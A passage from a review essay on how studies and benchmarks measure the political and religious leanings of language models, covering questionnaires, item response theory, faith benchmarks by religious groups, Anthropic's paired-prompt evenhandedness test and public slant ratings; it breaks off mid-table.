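- *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier studies of forced choice that contradict one another. One found that answers became nearly random after correction for the order of the options, while another found that cultural leanings grew stronger without set options.

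The broad direction of a model's lean seems more stable than its exact position. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the Compass questions for two models in 2024, both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, though rewording could move them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Compass for large comparisons because earlier research found that models lean the same way on different tests. Grok's results in the Brookings study are an exception.

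Aldahoul and colleagues checked their voter survey with five other prompts. When they reworded the instruction, the 33 models that kept answering had an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They call the positions "essentially invariant", which seems too strong. If a model supported half the proposals each time, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that it changed about 15 per cent of its answers. That is tolerable for an average over 46 questions, but not for determining a model's position on divorce from a single question.

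#### Models that decline to answer

A forced choice also hides the difference between a model that has a lean and one that avoids taking sides. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, separated the two with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to allow for questions of unequal difficulty. Their models answered 105 political statements in free text, and another model classed each response as agreement, disagreement or a refusal to take sides. The first stage estimates the chance of avoidance with a standard formula:

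P(avoid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

θ is the model's tendency to avoid political statements. β is the level of that tendency at which a model would avoid this particular statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates evasive models from forthcoming ones. A second stage estimates left-right leaning from the remaining answers.

GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side 92.55 per cent of the time, and a very small Llama model did so 55.02 per cent of the time. Versions that Wachter and colleagues trained to be liberal or conservative seldom did. The researchers conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies claimed. The avoidance figures show that forced-choice questions had misrepresented GPT-3.5's usual behaviour, but a model can decline to take sides and still frame every answer in secular terms. The researchers showed only that the ordinary models' leanings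 fell between those of the partisan versions, so the ordinary models could still lean noticeably to one side. They call the work a pilot, and both models are old.

Some newer products still often avoid answering. In the Brookings tests, Gemini refused throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an option but said the choice was arbitrary. A political position calculated from such answers would mean very little.

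### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two models, A and B, give the same answers to every question on the Political Compass and OpinionQA, whatever the wording. Both disagree that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. A user then asks each for the natural-law case for marriage as the lifelong union of a man and a woman.

*Illustration: model A.*

> In marriage a man and a woman give themselves to each other for life, in body as well as mind. Their bodies are made for the one act that conceives children, which neither can complete alone, and a child has a claim on both his parents for many years. So the promise has to be permanent and exclusive. A couple who cannot have children are still married, because they have made the same gift of themselves. The law did not invent this union, but it can teach people to honour or forget it.

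*Illustration: model B.*

> According to natural law, marriage is between a man and a woman because that is how animals reproduce, and whatever is natural is right. The purpose of marriage is to produce as many children as possible. It has always been this way, the Bible commands it, and people who live differently are unnatural.

Many adherents of natural law would accept A's statement, though some might want a fuller account of why the bodily union matters so much. They would reject B's. In their tradition, "natural" refers to the proper end of human beings, so the habits of animals prove nothing. The argument is also supposed to work for people who don't accept the Bible, and B's account of the purpose of marriage would leave infertile couples unmarried. A secular reader who already rejects the conclusion might notice none of these problems.

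No score from the questionnaire could distinguish the two models, because their answers are the same. Adding a question about whether marriage is by nature between a man and a woman wouldn't help, since both could give the same answer. A question about whether natural law treats infertile couples as married might expose B, but it would test knowledge of the tradition, and a model could recall the right answer from memory.

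Now add model C, which gives conservative answers on both tests and writes about as well as A. The figures are invented:

| Model | Compass position (economic, social) | Adherents who accept its case for marriage |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3, −4 | 60% |
| B | −3, −4 | 10% |
| C | +5, +4 | 60% |

Models A and B fall together on the questionnaire, but adherents group A with C. A student who has to defend indissoluble marriage in a seminar could use A or C, but B would serve them badly. C's right-leaning score doesn't explain its skill, since a model could pick every conservative option and still argue as poorly as B. Arya's results raise this possibility but don't settle it, because Brookings tested which answers Arya chose, not how well it could defend them.

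### Central position and range

The questionnaire doesn't measure how far a model can move from its usual position. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's outputs as points on a map. The model's *central position* is the middle of those points, and its *range* is how much of the map they cover. Two models might both average −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, but when asked, one can voice views from −5 to 1 and the other from −9 to 8. They have the same central position but very different ranges.

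Researchers sometimes call this range a model's Overton window, after the political term for the views considered acceptable at a given time. Sakhawat and colleagues cite Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, who mapped which views models would express or refuse and found that the width of the window was separate from its central position. They also cite Poole-Dayan and others, who found that models that covered more legitimate viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. A neutral-looking default is therefore not evidence that a model can voice many views.

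A wide range does not show skill either. Model B's caricature is clearly on the conservative side of the map, perhaps further out than Model A's more careful argument, so a measure of range might rank B above A. Adherents still have to judge whether they would recognise the statement at each point.

### Where postliberals disappear

A left-right axis can place postliberals only by adding together views that they hold for one reason and other people hold for different reasons. In this invented four-question test, each left-wing answer scores −1 and each right-wing answer scores +1:

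| Statement | Postliberal | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| The government should strengthen unions | Agree (−1) | Disagree (+1) |
| The rich should pay more tax | Agree (−1) | Disagree (+1) |
| Divorce should be harder to get | Agree (+1) | Disagree (−1) |
| Shops should close on Sundays | Agree (+1) | Disagree (−1) |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The postliberal and the libertarian disagree on every statement in the test, but both score zero, which counts as centrist. A model that agreed with every statement would give the same answers as the postliberal and also score zero.

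A questionnaire with two axes, such as the Political Compass, would separate the postliberal from the libertarian, placing the first in the left-authoritarian quarter and the second in the opposite one. But it could place a communist planner who wanted to close the churches beside the postliberal, because the coordinates reflect support for state power and not its purpose. In the voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, the single best axis captured only 32 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

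Their measure of consistency has a similar limitation. It counts someone who supports unions and opposes abortion as inconsistent, because one answer is liberal and the other conservative. Vermeule would say that both positions follow from the common good and that the usual American combinations are incoherent. *PoliticsBench* at least reports tradition and collective responsibility separately, so a postliberal would score high on both, but its overall score counts them in opposite directions.

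Models may also have learned which political positions usually go together. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers, and its answers moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Training on left-leaning economic answers moved it left on most of the same subjects. If models link subjects this way, a model that starts arguing for unions and higher wages may shift towards liberal views of the family unless the request is specific. Nobody seems to have tested this on postliberalism, and a link that appears after extra training may not stop a model from following clear instructions.

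Another approach avoids fixing the axes in advance. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The main division ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and a second concerned China and the world order. This method can find differences that no questionnaire writer thought of. But it still measures which people a model describes favourably, and a model could describe Deneen favourably while getting his argument wrong.

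### What questionnaires do better

Questionnaires are very cheap to repeat. Wachter and colleagues collected about 66,000 answers and paid less than $10 for access to OpenAI's models. Repetition also exposes faults in the method. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped one untuned Mistral model from their comparison because it answered "support" to every item when that option came first and "oppose" to every item when the order was reversed.

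For the three other model families in that comparison, the researchers could see at which stage of training the lean appeared. They gave the same questions ten times to both the version trained only to predict text and the version later tuned as an assistant. Most of the untuned versions were near the centre, but the tuned ones all moved left, to around the position of strong Democrats. A developer could repeat this test after every round of training, whereas convening panels of evangelicals and integralists that often would be impractical.

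OpinionQA compares a model's answers with Pew survey data, so it can show whether the model's usual answers are closer to those of weekly churchgoers or of people who never attend. A panel of adherents can't show this, though it can tell when a model's account of their faith is wrong. The comparison is possible for any group that Pew has surveyed in large enough numbers. It is least useful for postliberals, because Pew has no category for them.

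Questionnaires can also detect a lean that skilled advocacy would hide. Adherents who read only the cases for marriage that they had requested would find models A and C equally good. A Catholic school that chose A as a tutor on that evidence might learn only later that, when pupils ask which view of marriage is right, A regularly chooses the one their teachers reject.

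## How religious groups have graded language models

The Catholic school in that example could also consult evaluations that religious organisations have designed. At least three American groups have published one. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* appeared in September 2025. Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches, released a Christian version of its Flourishing AI Benchmark that December, and a consortium of four religious universities released the AllFaith Benchmark in May 2026.

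*JaleesBench* (2026), which tests AI assistants as spiritual company, sorts earlier work by whether it measures a model's accuracy about a tradition, its tendency to bring up religion unprompted, or the character its answers show. None of the three American groups tested whether a model can speak for a tradition on request, which is a different ability. They graded what models write when nobody has named a viewpoint, so their results are mostly evidence about the models' default stance.

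| Test | Who wrote the standard | Who graded | What the models answered | Nearest standard of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Christian Benchmark | An evangelical organisation and seven scholars | The same scholars | Seven common questions about Christianity | Endorsement |
| AllFaith, mentions of religion | University researchers | A language model | 150 everyday moral questions | None |
| AllFaith, conversion | University researchers | A language model, which six people checked | Requests for thoughts on changing religion | None, though it touches on sympathy |
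| Flourishing AI, Christian version | Gloo | Language models playing Christian experts | 807 questions about living well | Endorsement by a simulated Christian |

### Seven scholars and the Nicene Creed

The Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical churches in the Reformed tradition, tested the free versions of seven AI platforms on seven of the most common Google searches about Christianity. It kept the wording of the searches and gave the platforms no context. The questions were who Jesus is, whether he really lived, whether he rose again, what the gospel is, whether the Bible is reliable, whether there is a God and why he lets people suffer. Seven Christian scholars marked the answers by hand.

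A score of 65 or more meant an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief shared by Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants. A score of 80 or more meant it also reflected the Coalition's founding documents and other historic Protestant confessions. An answer to "What is the gospel?" that accurately stated Catholic belief could therefore score below 80.

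DeepSeek R1 scored highest, closely followed by Perplexity, a search tool that draws on several models. The scholars judged that these two broadly guided readers towards Christian faith. They put Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in a middle group, and judged that Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Meta model that the Coalition calls Llama 3.7 guided readers away from the faith. Llama scored by far the lowest. Both leaders scored well below 80 overall. DeepSeek averaged 69 after the Coalition excluded two questions that the model had answered badly, and Perplexity's lowest score on any question was 61. Across all the platforms, "What is the gospel?" averaged 66, and no other question averaged more than 57.

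The Coalition thinks models did well on the gospel question because the internet contains so much good writing about the gospel. The question also has the advantage of wording that points to Christianity. Most of the others, such as whether God exists, leave it unclear whose answer the user wants.

The Coalition's main complaint is about "all sides" answers. When asked who Jesus is, GPT-4o gave a Christian account, then a Muslim one, then a historian's, then brief Jewish and non-religious views. Gemini did much the same, and both surrounded their answers with paragraphs about how varied opinions are. The scholars found Gemini's statements of Christian belief fairly consistent with the creed, but the Coalition objected that readers would see Christianity as one option among many.

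The Coalition wants a model to answer from within the tradition a question belongs to, then ask whether the user wanted a different one. That approach would work well for "What is the gospel?" But Muslims also have a detailed answer to "Who is Jesus?", and "Does God exist?" belongs to no single tradition. If a model answered those questions from a Christian perspective by default, it would favour one religion, and the Coalition says it wants every religion treated the same way.

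The scholars' marks come closest to measuring endorsement, since an answer did well if it made the case the scholars would make themselves. But the marks reward both accuracy and advocacy. An answer could describe Christian belief correctly and still lose marks for giving Muslim belief equal space. A single total can't show how many marks a platform lost for errors and how many for balance. The Coalition also doesn't report whether the scholars knew which platform had written each answer, or how closely their marks agreed.

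#### Whether alignment teams explain the differences

The Coalition attributes the differences between platforms to "alignment teams", the employees who shape a model's behaviour after its first stage of training. It argues that the platforms use similar technology and training text, so only these teams' decisions could produce such different answers. It also found that most of a platform's answers to a given question opened with the same sentences, which it considers mathematically improbable without human interference.

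The platforms were less alike than this argument requires. The winning entry was a small model that combines work by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Perplexity searches the web and passes questions to whichever model suits them. Grok often cited X and Reddit, which the Coalition says no other platform did. Outsiders also can't confirm that the platforms were trained on similar text. Any of these differences could change an answer about the resurrection even if no one at the company had made a decision about religion.

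Repeated sentences are also less surprising than the Coalition thinks. Some openings, such as the encyclopedia-style "Jesus is a central figure in Christianity", are very probable. If a model gives each word in a 15-word sentence a 97 per cent chance, the whole sentence will appear in about 63 per cent (0.97¹⁵) of its answers. Preference training may well make such openings more common, but a company could end up with them without discussing how its model should talk about Jesus.

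The Coalition's explanation of DeepSeek's results doesn't support its argument. It suggests that DeepSeek did well because people had interfered less with the model's answers about religion, and it suspects Chinese censorship where the model did badly. But the Coalition's own description of how companies align their models mentions 1.5 million training examples that people selected for an earlier DeepSeek model.

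Later training probably accounts for some of the differences. Aldahoul and colleagues found that tuned models gave more liberal answers than their untuned versions. In the AllFaith conversion test, about 36 per cent of the variation in scores depended on which model was answering, either in general or for particular religions. The researchers think the first stage of training is unlikely to explain all of that variation. But neither result shows that a company set out to treat Christianity in a particular way. The Coalition could test its theory by putting the seven questions to one model before and after tuning, because comparing finished products from different companies can't isolate the cause.

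All of these models are now old. The Coalition found that Llama 4 did much better in early results than the model it had graded. It promised an update for late 2025 and a much larger second edition for 2026, with questions on ethics and a measure of flattery. In July 2026 its website still listed the second edition as planned, and no newer edition seems to have appeared since.

The Coalition left out prompts that name a creed because it believes every platform can get full marks on them. That may be true, but the Coalition published no scores to support it. Those prompts would have tested whether a model can speak as a Christian when asked.

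### Counting mentions of religion

The AllFaith Benchmark comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, whose members are Brigham Young University (BYU), Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. The idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, according to Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed David Wingate, the BYU computer scientist who leads the research. The consortium's first paper, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, is about questions that don't mention religion but that believers often turn to religion to answer, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"

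The researchers started with about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Software extracted roughly 1.2 million possible questions, which language models and then people narrowed to 205. The researchers added 138 more, mainly from religious contributors. They then surveyed 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten of the 343 questions on how much they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

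They put the questions to 27 models and kept the 150 questions where the models' answers differed most from people's expectations. Religion appeared in 8.4 per cent of the answers to these. Depending on the topic, 45 to 59 per cent of people expected religion to come up, and 5 to 16 per cent of answers mentioned it, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*.

The researchers chose questions that had a wide gap, so a wide gap was certain and shouldn't be generalized to all moral questions. Earlier, they had told the language models that filtered the questions to keep only those to which a strong answer would probably need religion or spirituality. That helps explain why the people surveyed so often thought religion was relevant.

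The survey asked people to imagine the questions coming up "in conversation between two ordinary people" rather than with a chatbot. Someone may expect a friend to mention prayer after a death in the family without wanting a chatbot to do so. Across all the questions, the average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, which meant "maybe".

#### What a mention is worth

The models' scores measure only whether religion is present. A grading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated each answer from 0 to 4, but the researchers then counted every rating above 0 as a full mark. Suppose a Catholic widow asks how to cope with her husband's death. These invented replies would all earn the same score:

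- "Some people find prayer helpful."
- "Catholics believe that good people become angels when they die."
- "Many Catholics have a Mass said for the person who has died, and your parish priest could arrange one."

The second misstates Catholic teaching, and only the third would help her much. An argument against lying that followed Aquinas closely but never mentioned God, the Church or moral law would probably score nothing. Wingate and his colleagues acknowledge that a model can mention religion in a shallow way, or agree with religious values without naming them.

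The grading model seems to have had trouble applying even this simple rule. To illustrate an answer with no religious content, the paper prints GPT-5.4's reply to someone who thinks they made many mistakes in the past year. The reply ends by suggesting a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", and a spiritual advisor seems close enough to a religious leader to count.

The paper's abstract and results section also conflict on when models leave religion out. The abstract says models bring it up more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage. The results section reports nearly the opposite, with higher scores for grief and lower ones for ethics and the meaning of life. The published figures support the results section. Axios reports 16 per cent for grief and 5 per cent for ethics, and Deseret News reports 3 per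 cent for existential questions.

The way the researchers chose the questions may explain the conflict. If models often mentioned religion when people asked about death, their answers would have differed little from what people expected, and the researchers would have dropped many of those questions. The abstract may describe the larger pool, and the results section the 150 questions that remained. In any case, the paper emphasizes that models treat religion as philosophy and ignore its practical use, a claim that doesn't fit the scores on the final benchmark.

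Press reports also differ on how many models the consortium tested. BYU announced 14, but the papers describe 27 models in the test of mentions and 20 in the conversion test. Axios explains that the published results of the first test included only 14 of the 27. Reports also differ on a third paper, about how little research there is on religious bias in AI. BYU reports that 0.2 per cent of more than 12,000 papers on AI bias deal with religion, or about 25 papers, while Deseret News prints .02 per cent, or two or three papers. BYU's figure is more likely to be right, since the research came from there.

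### Advice on changing religion

For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, the consortium's researchers posed as a lifelong member of one religion who now felt drawn to another, and asked each of 20 models only for its thoughts. They covered all 182 possible changes among 14 outlooks, including atheism and agnosticism, which produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1, for strong discouragement, to 7, for strong encouragement. Six people checked its grades by scoring 28 of the answers themselves, and they mostly agreed with it.

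The researchers measured how far models favoured a religion by subtracting one average from another:

preference = average score when the user wants to join − average score when the user wants to leave

A model's preference for each religion is Δ = J − L, where J is its average score when people want to join and L is its average score when members want to leave. If a model scores 5 on average when people want to become Catholic and 4 when Catholics want to leave, its preference for Catholicism is +1. A model that encouraged or discouraged every change equally would have a preference of zero for every religion.

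On average, the models' preference was highest for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and lowest for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All twenty models agreed only in favouring Catholics and disfavouring Jehovah's Witnesses, so Axios overstates the agreement when it reports that every model showed the average pattern. Grok 4.20, for example, favoured atheism and agnosticism, and BYU reports that it was biased against the Bahá'í Faith. For most of the other religions, the models disagreed about whether joining or leaving was better.

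The paper takes no position on whether these preferences amount to bias, because religions differ in how much they demand and how they treat people who leave. But in his interview, Wingate called the unevenness "essentially a form of bias" that companies should remove. He suspects that models absorbed a lot of hostile writing about Jehovah's Witnesses and that the companies never checked for it, though they had checked for hostility to Jews and Muslims.

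The score measures only how encouraging an answer is, so a high score for becoming Catholic doesn't show that the model described Catholicism correctly. When told that a Protestant felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 listed strong community and serious Bible study among their attractions, then warned about shunning and pressure to conform. The answer received a 2 because it was discouraging. A Witness might accept the doctrinal differences it described, but object to its account of shunning and to its failure to explain why members think the discipline is worth it.

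Grok 4.20 brought up religion more than any other model in the test of mentions, but it treated religions the least evenly in the conversion test. A believer who saw only the first result might choose it as the most sympathetic model, but a Jehovah's Witness would probably be disappointed with it.

In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), Baylor ethicist Paul Martens says he wants the benchmarks to test whether models "fairly and accurately reflect our lived traditions". The first tests don't do this. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that a second phase will give models information about the user and probably look at the quality of the advice. If a model gives a Jewish user a Jewish answer, he wants to know, "Was it a good Jewish answer or not?" That is much closer to an ideological Turing test, especially if the judges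 are Jewish. Wingate expects the second phase to be harder because people within a faith disagree.

### Language models playing Christian experts

Gloo's original Flourishing AI Benchmark, from July 2025, grades how well answers support a good life in seven areas taken from Harvard's research on human flourishing. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the Christian version. Its standard is based on the Nicene Creed and leaves out matters on which churches disagree, such as the sacraments. It also leaves out politics and the culture wars, so it doesn't cover many of the positions that divide traditionalists from liberals.

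A little under half of the benchmark's 807 questions have a correct answer, which software can check against a key. The rest ask for advice or judgement, and language models grade the replies after being told to act as a Christian expert in the relevant area. A panel of human specialists reviewed the questions, but Skytland and colleagues leave it to future work to have theologians, pastors and ordinary believers check the grading.

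Gloo tested 20 models in December 2025 and graded them by both the general and the Christian standard. Their average scores out of 100 were:

| Area | Christian standard | General standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 48 | 79 | −31 |
| Happiness | 61 | 82 | −21 |
| Meaning | 55 | 74 | −19 |
| Finances | 67 | 83 | −16 |
| Relationships | 73 | 84 | −11 |
| Character | 56 | 66 | −10 |
| Health | 75 | 80 | −5 |
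| Overall | 61 | 78 | −17 |

The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together, so one weak area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model with 90 in six areas and 30 in Faith would score about 77, compared with an ordinary average of 81. By the Christian standard, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored highest, with 70, and a small Llama model scored lowest, with 41.

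Skytland and colleagues interpret the drop as a reduced ability to keep to a Christian outlook, but a change of standard is enough to produce it. The Christian standard rewards Christian reasoning, which most of the questions don't ask for. An answer about saving money that never mentions stewardship will lose marks even if the model could write a good sermon on it. Grading by a Muslim or Buddhist standard might produce a similar drop, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. The paper also states that models can produce "confessional content when directly prompted", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lack the ability.

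The paper's examples are more informative than its totals because they show how secular wording replaces Christian wording. In one example, a user has a successful career but feels empty. The typical answer recommends reflecting on "core values", perhaps seeing a therapist, and serving "a cause larger than yourself". The answer that scores well quotes Augustine on the restless heart and describes purpose as a calling from God. When another user struggles to forgive a friend, the typical answer describes forgiveness as good for the person who forgives, while the better-scoring answer describes it as something Christians owe because God has forgiven them.

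A believer would recognise the advice in both typical answers but not the reason for it. The secular economist's imagined defence of the family had the same problem, but here nobody had asked the models to speak as Christians, and neither user had mentioned being one. The paper doesn't name the models that wrote the answers, so readers can't tell how common the pattern is in any particular product.

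Using language models as judges is a particular weakness when the question is whether models understand a tradition. A model playing a Christian expert has to rely on its own picture of Christianity. If that picture is a caricature, the model may reward answers that share it, such as one that adds a Bible verse to ordinary therapeutic advice. Skytland and colleagues report that the pattern of results held across different simulated experts, but those experts could all share the same mistake. Trusting the scores requires assuming that models can already think like Christians well enough to judge, which is much of what an ideological Turing test is supposed to measure.

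Gloo also has a commercial interest in the result. In its announcement of the Christian benchmark, Gloo said that models it had trained on Christian material beat others by more than 30 points on Faith. A company that writes the standard and trains its own models on the same outlook is likely to score well. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (June 2026) covers more models and finds that scores still drop from the general to the Christian standard, so the pattern isn't confined to the models of 2025. The objections to the December scores also apply to these newer ones.

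Skytland and colleagues propose putting the same questions to the same models with an added instruction to respond from a Christian perspective, then comparing the two sets of scores. If the Faith score rose from 48 to 85, it would show that the models already had the Christian material but left it out by default. If it rose only to 55, either the models would have learned less about Christianity than people assume, or the judges would be marking them down for something else. Human Christians would have to read the answers to find out which.

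## How readers and developers have tested political fairness

AI companies also test their own models, mostly on politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes the ideological Turing test in its list of what the company wants from Claude in political conversations. When a user asks, Claude should be able to give the best case for most viewpoints, "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". Claude can meet this standard without being mistaken for a believer, as long as believers recognize their view in the answer and like the case it makes.

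In ordinary answers, Anthropic mostly wants Claude to keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, use neutral terms, and give several perspectives where people disagree about morals or evidence. Since early 2024 it has also trained its models towards written character traits, which include respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints" and answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model that always followed the second trait would fail an ideological Turing test, because a good defence of indissoluble marriage has to sound like something a conservative would write. The aims are compatible only if the model sets that trait aside when a user asks for one side.

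Other developers have described similar goals. Meta wants its Llama models to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", as quoted in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has stressed reducing bias. In October 2025 it announced that GPT-5 had shown less political bias in OpenAI's own tests than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*.

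### Paired requests from opposite sides

Anthropic's published evaluation leaves out the people whose views Claude is supposed to describe. It relies on *paired prompts*, which are two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded six models' answers on three measures:

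- *Even-handedness* is whether the model helps equally with both requests, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives* is how often an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a sentence beginning "however".
- *Refusals* is how often the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic regards these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89. Llama 4 Maverick scored 66, despite Meta's stated aim. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side most often, in 46 per cent of its answers, compared with 35 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Llama refused 9 per cent of requests, the highest rate of any model, while Grok refused almost none.

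Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their companies' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without any. Claude's instructions included following the aims above. Anthropic has found that such instructions can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, so GPT-5's score may not reflect how ChatGPT behaved for its users. The evaluation also covered mainly American politics and only single answers to short prompts. All six models are now old.

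Stray and colleagues object that companies test only the liberal-conservative divide, use no human judges and hide their methods. The complaint about hidden methods seems unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grader instructions. The other two objections are more serious for anyone interested in traditionalists.

Tests of even-handedness compare two answers, so a model can score well by misrepresenting both sides to the same degree. For example, a model might be asked for one essay arguing that the law should make divorce harder and another arguing that divorce should stay easy. It writes four careful paragraphs for each, citing research on children's schooling and household income in the first and research on women's safety in the second. A grader looking for equal depth and evidence would probably give the pair full marks, but a Catholic who believes that no court can dissolve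 a marriage wouldn't find her reason in the first essay.

The measure could also penalise a model for representing a tradition accurately. A natural-law argument against divorce starts from the nature of marriage and may cite no studies, while the case for easy divorce may cite a dozen. If the grader takes "strength of evidence" to mean research findings, it will rate the two essays as unequal, even though each one faithfully represents how its side argues.

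The score for opposing perspectives can conflict more directly with Anthropic's stated aim. In the invented report on Sunday trading, the critics' reply at the end helped the Catholic judge see that no believer had written the report. Anthropic's grader would count that reply as acknowledging the other side. A user who asks for the case in a believer's voice does not want the critics' reply, though one who asks a general question about Sunday trading may well want it.

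### What agreement between graders shows

To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on only 85 per cent. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people.

Consistency is useful, but part of this agreement would occur by chance. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90 per cent. If two graders each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random, they would agree on 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²). An agreement of 92 per cent is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The human figure came from a separate evaluation, where the share of even-handed pairs may have differed, so the same correction might not apply to it.

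Graders can also agree and be wrong. If neither Claude nor GPT-5 notices that the essay on divorce leaves out the marriage bond, they will agree that the pair is even-handed, and adding a third model with the same blind spot would only make the grades look more reliable. The graders also worked from the same written instructions, which didn't include checking whether believers would recognise the argument.

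Disagreement among people may be informative. An evangelical and a secular liberal could read the same two essays and reach different verdicts because only one of them knows what is missing. An ideological Turing test is designed to detect that difference. Anthropic reports that its human graders agreed 85 per cent of the time but does not break this figure down by their beliefs, so the disagreements could reflect carelessness, real differences of judgement or both.

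Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the six models. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5's scores and GPT-5's was 0.86. Llama scored so far below the others that this is weak evidence of broader agreement. Two graders could produce a high correlation by agreeing only that Llama was the worst, even if they disagreed about the other five.

### Which party an answer seems to favour

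Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the political slant of language models' answers. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans the answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people compared answers head to head, making 180,126 judgements of partisan slant. On the resulting scale, zero is neutral and negative scores lean towards the Democrats.

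On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss the result as Republican suspicion of technology companies. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company promotes them as unbiased. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

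One question was whether to keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer supported abolition on the grounds that human life is valuable "even when someone has done something terrible". Readers saw this as left-leaning, and in American party terms it is. But the Catholic Church has taught since 2018 that the death penalty is inadmissible because it violates human dignity, so many Catholic traditionalists would recognise the argument as their own. Readers who must say which party an answer favours can't record whether it sounds Catholic or secular.

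The researchers also told models to be neutral. Readers, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and readers overall rated the answers as better. The neutral answers used more words like "complex", "careful" and "balance". A Google model's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and ended with a statement that the states remain divided. This is good evidence that a simple instruction can change how partisan an answer seems. It reveals little about whether the model stated either side well, since the cautious tone alone could reassure a reader.

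Hall himself told Harrison that perceived neutrality is "not a panacea". Readers may find a false statement neutral or a true one slanted, and a cautious answer may favour the status quo. Traditionalists would welcome caution about changing a Sunday closing law where it is still in force, but would see the same caution as defending the other side where legislators have already repealed it.

Limits on length can also create slant. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats a *Washington Post* test of whether ChatGPT gives arguments from both sides. The newspaper had limited answers to 30 words. Without that limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 per cent, and to 34 per cent without the rest of the newspaper's instructions, which included writing for ninth-graders. A model with room for only one argument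 must leave out the other side. Which side it chooses is still informative, but doesn't show how it would answer without a limit.

### Approval from people on both sides

Stray and colleagues start from a different idea of neutrality. They think a neutral answer is one that people on opposite sides approve of as much as possible and to the same degree. Suppose *s*₁ is one side's average approval of an answer and *s*₂ is the other side's. The researchers first discard every answer that another answer beats, meaning that it pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Among those, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap:

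neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

The first step matters because an answer that everyone hated equally would also have no gap.

The researchers collected 200 questions on 20 issues, nearly all from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models gave their ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote a case for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side between a neutral opening and closing. Answers were meant to be about 150 words. Participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

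| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
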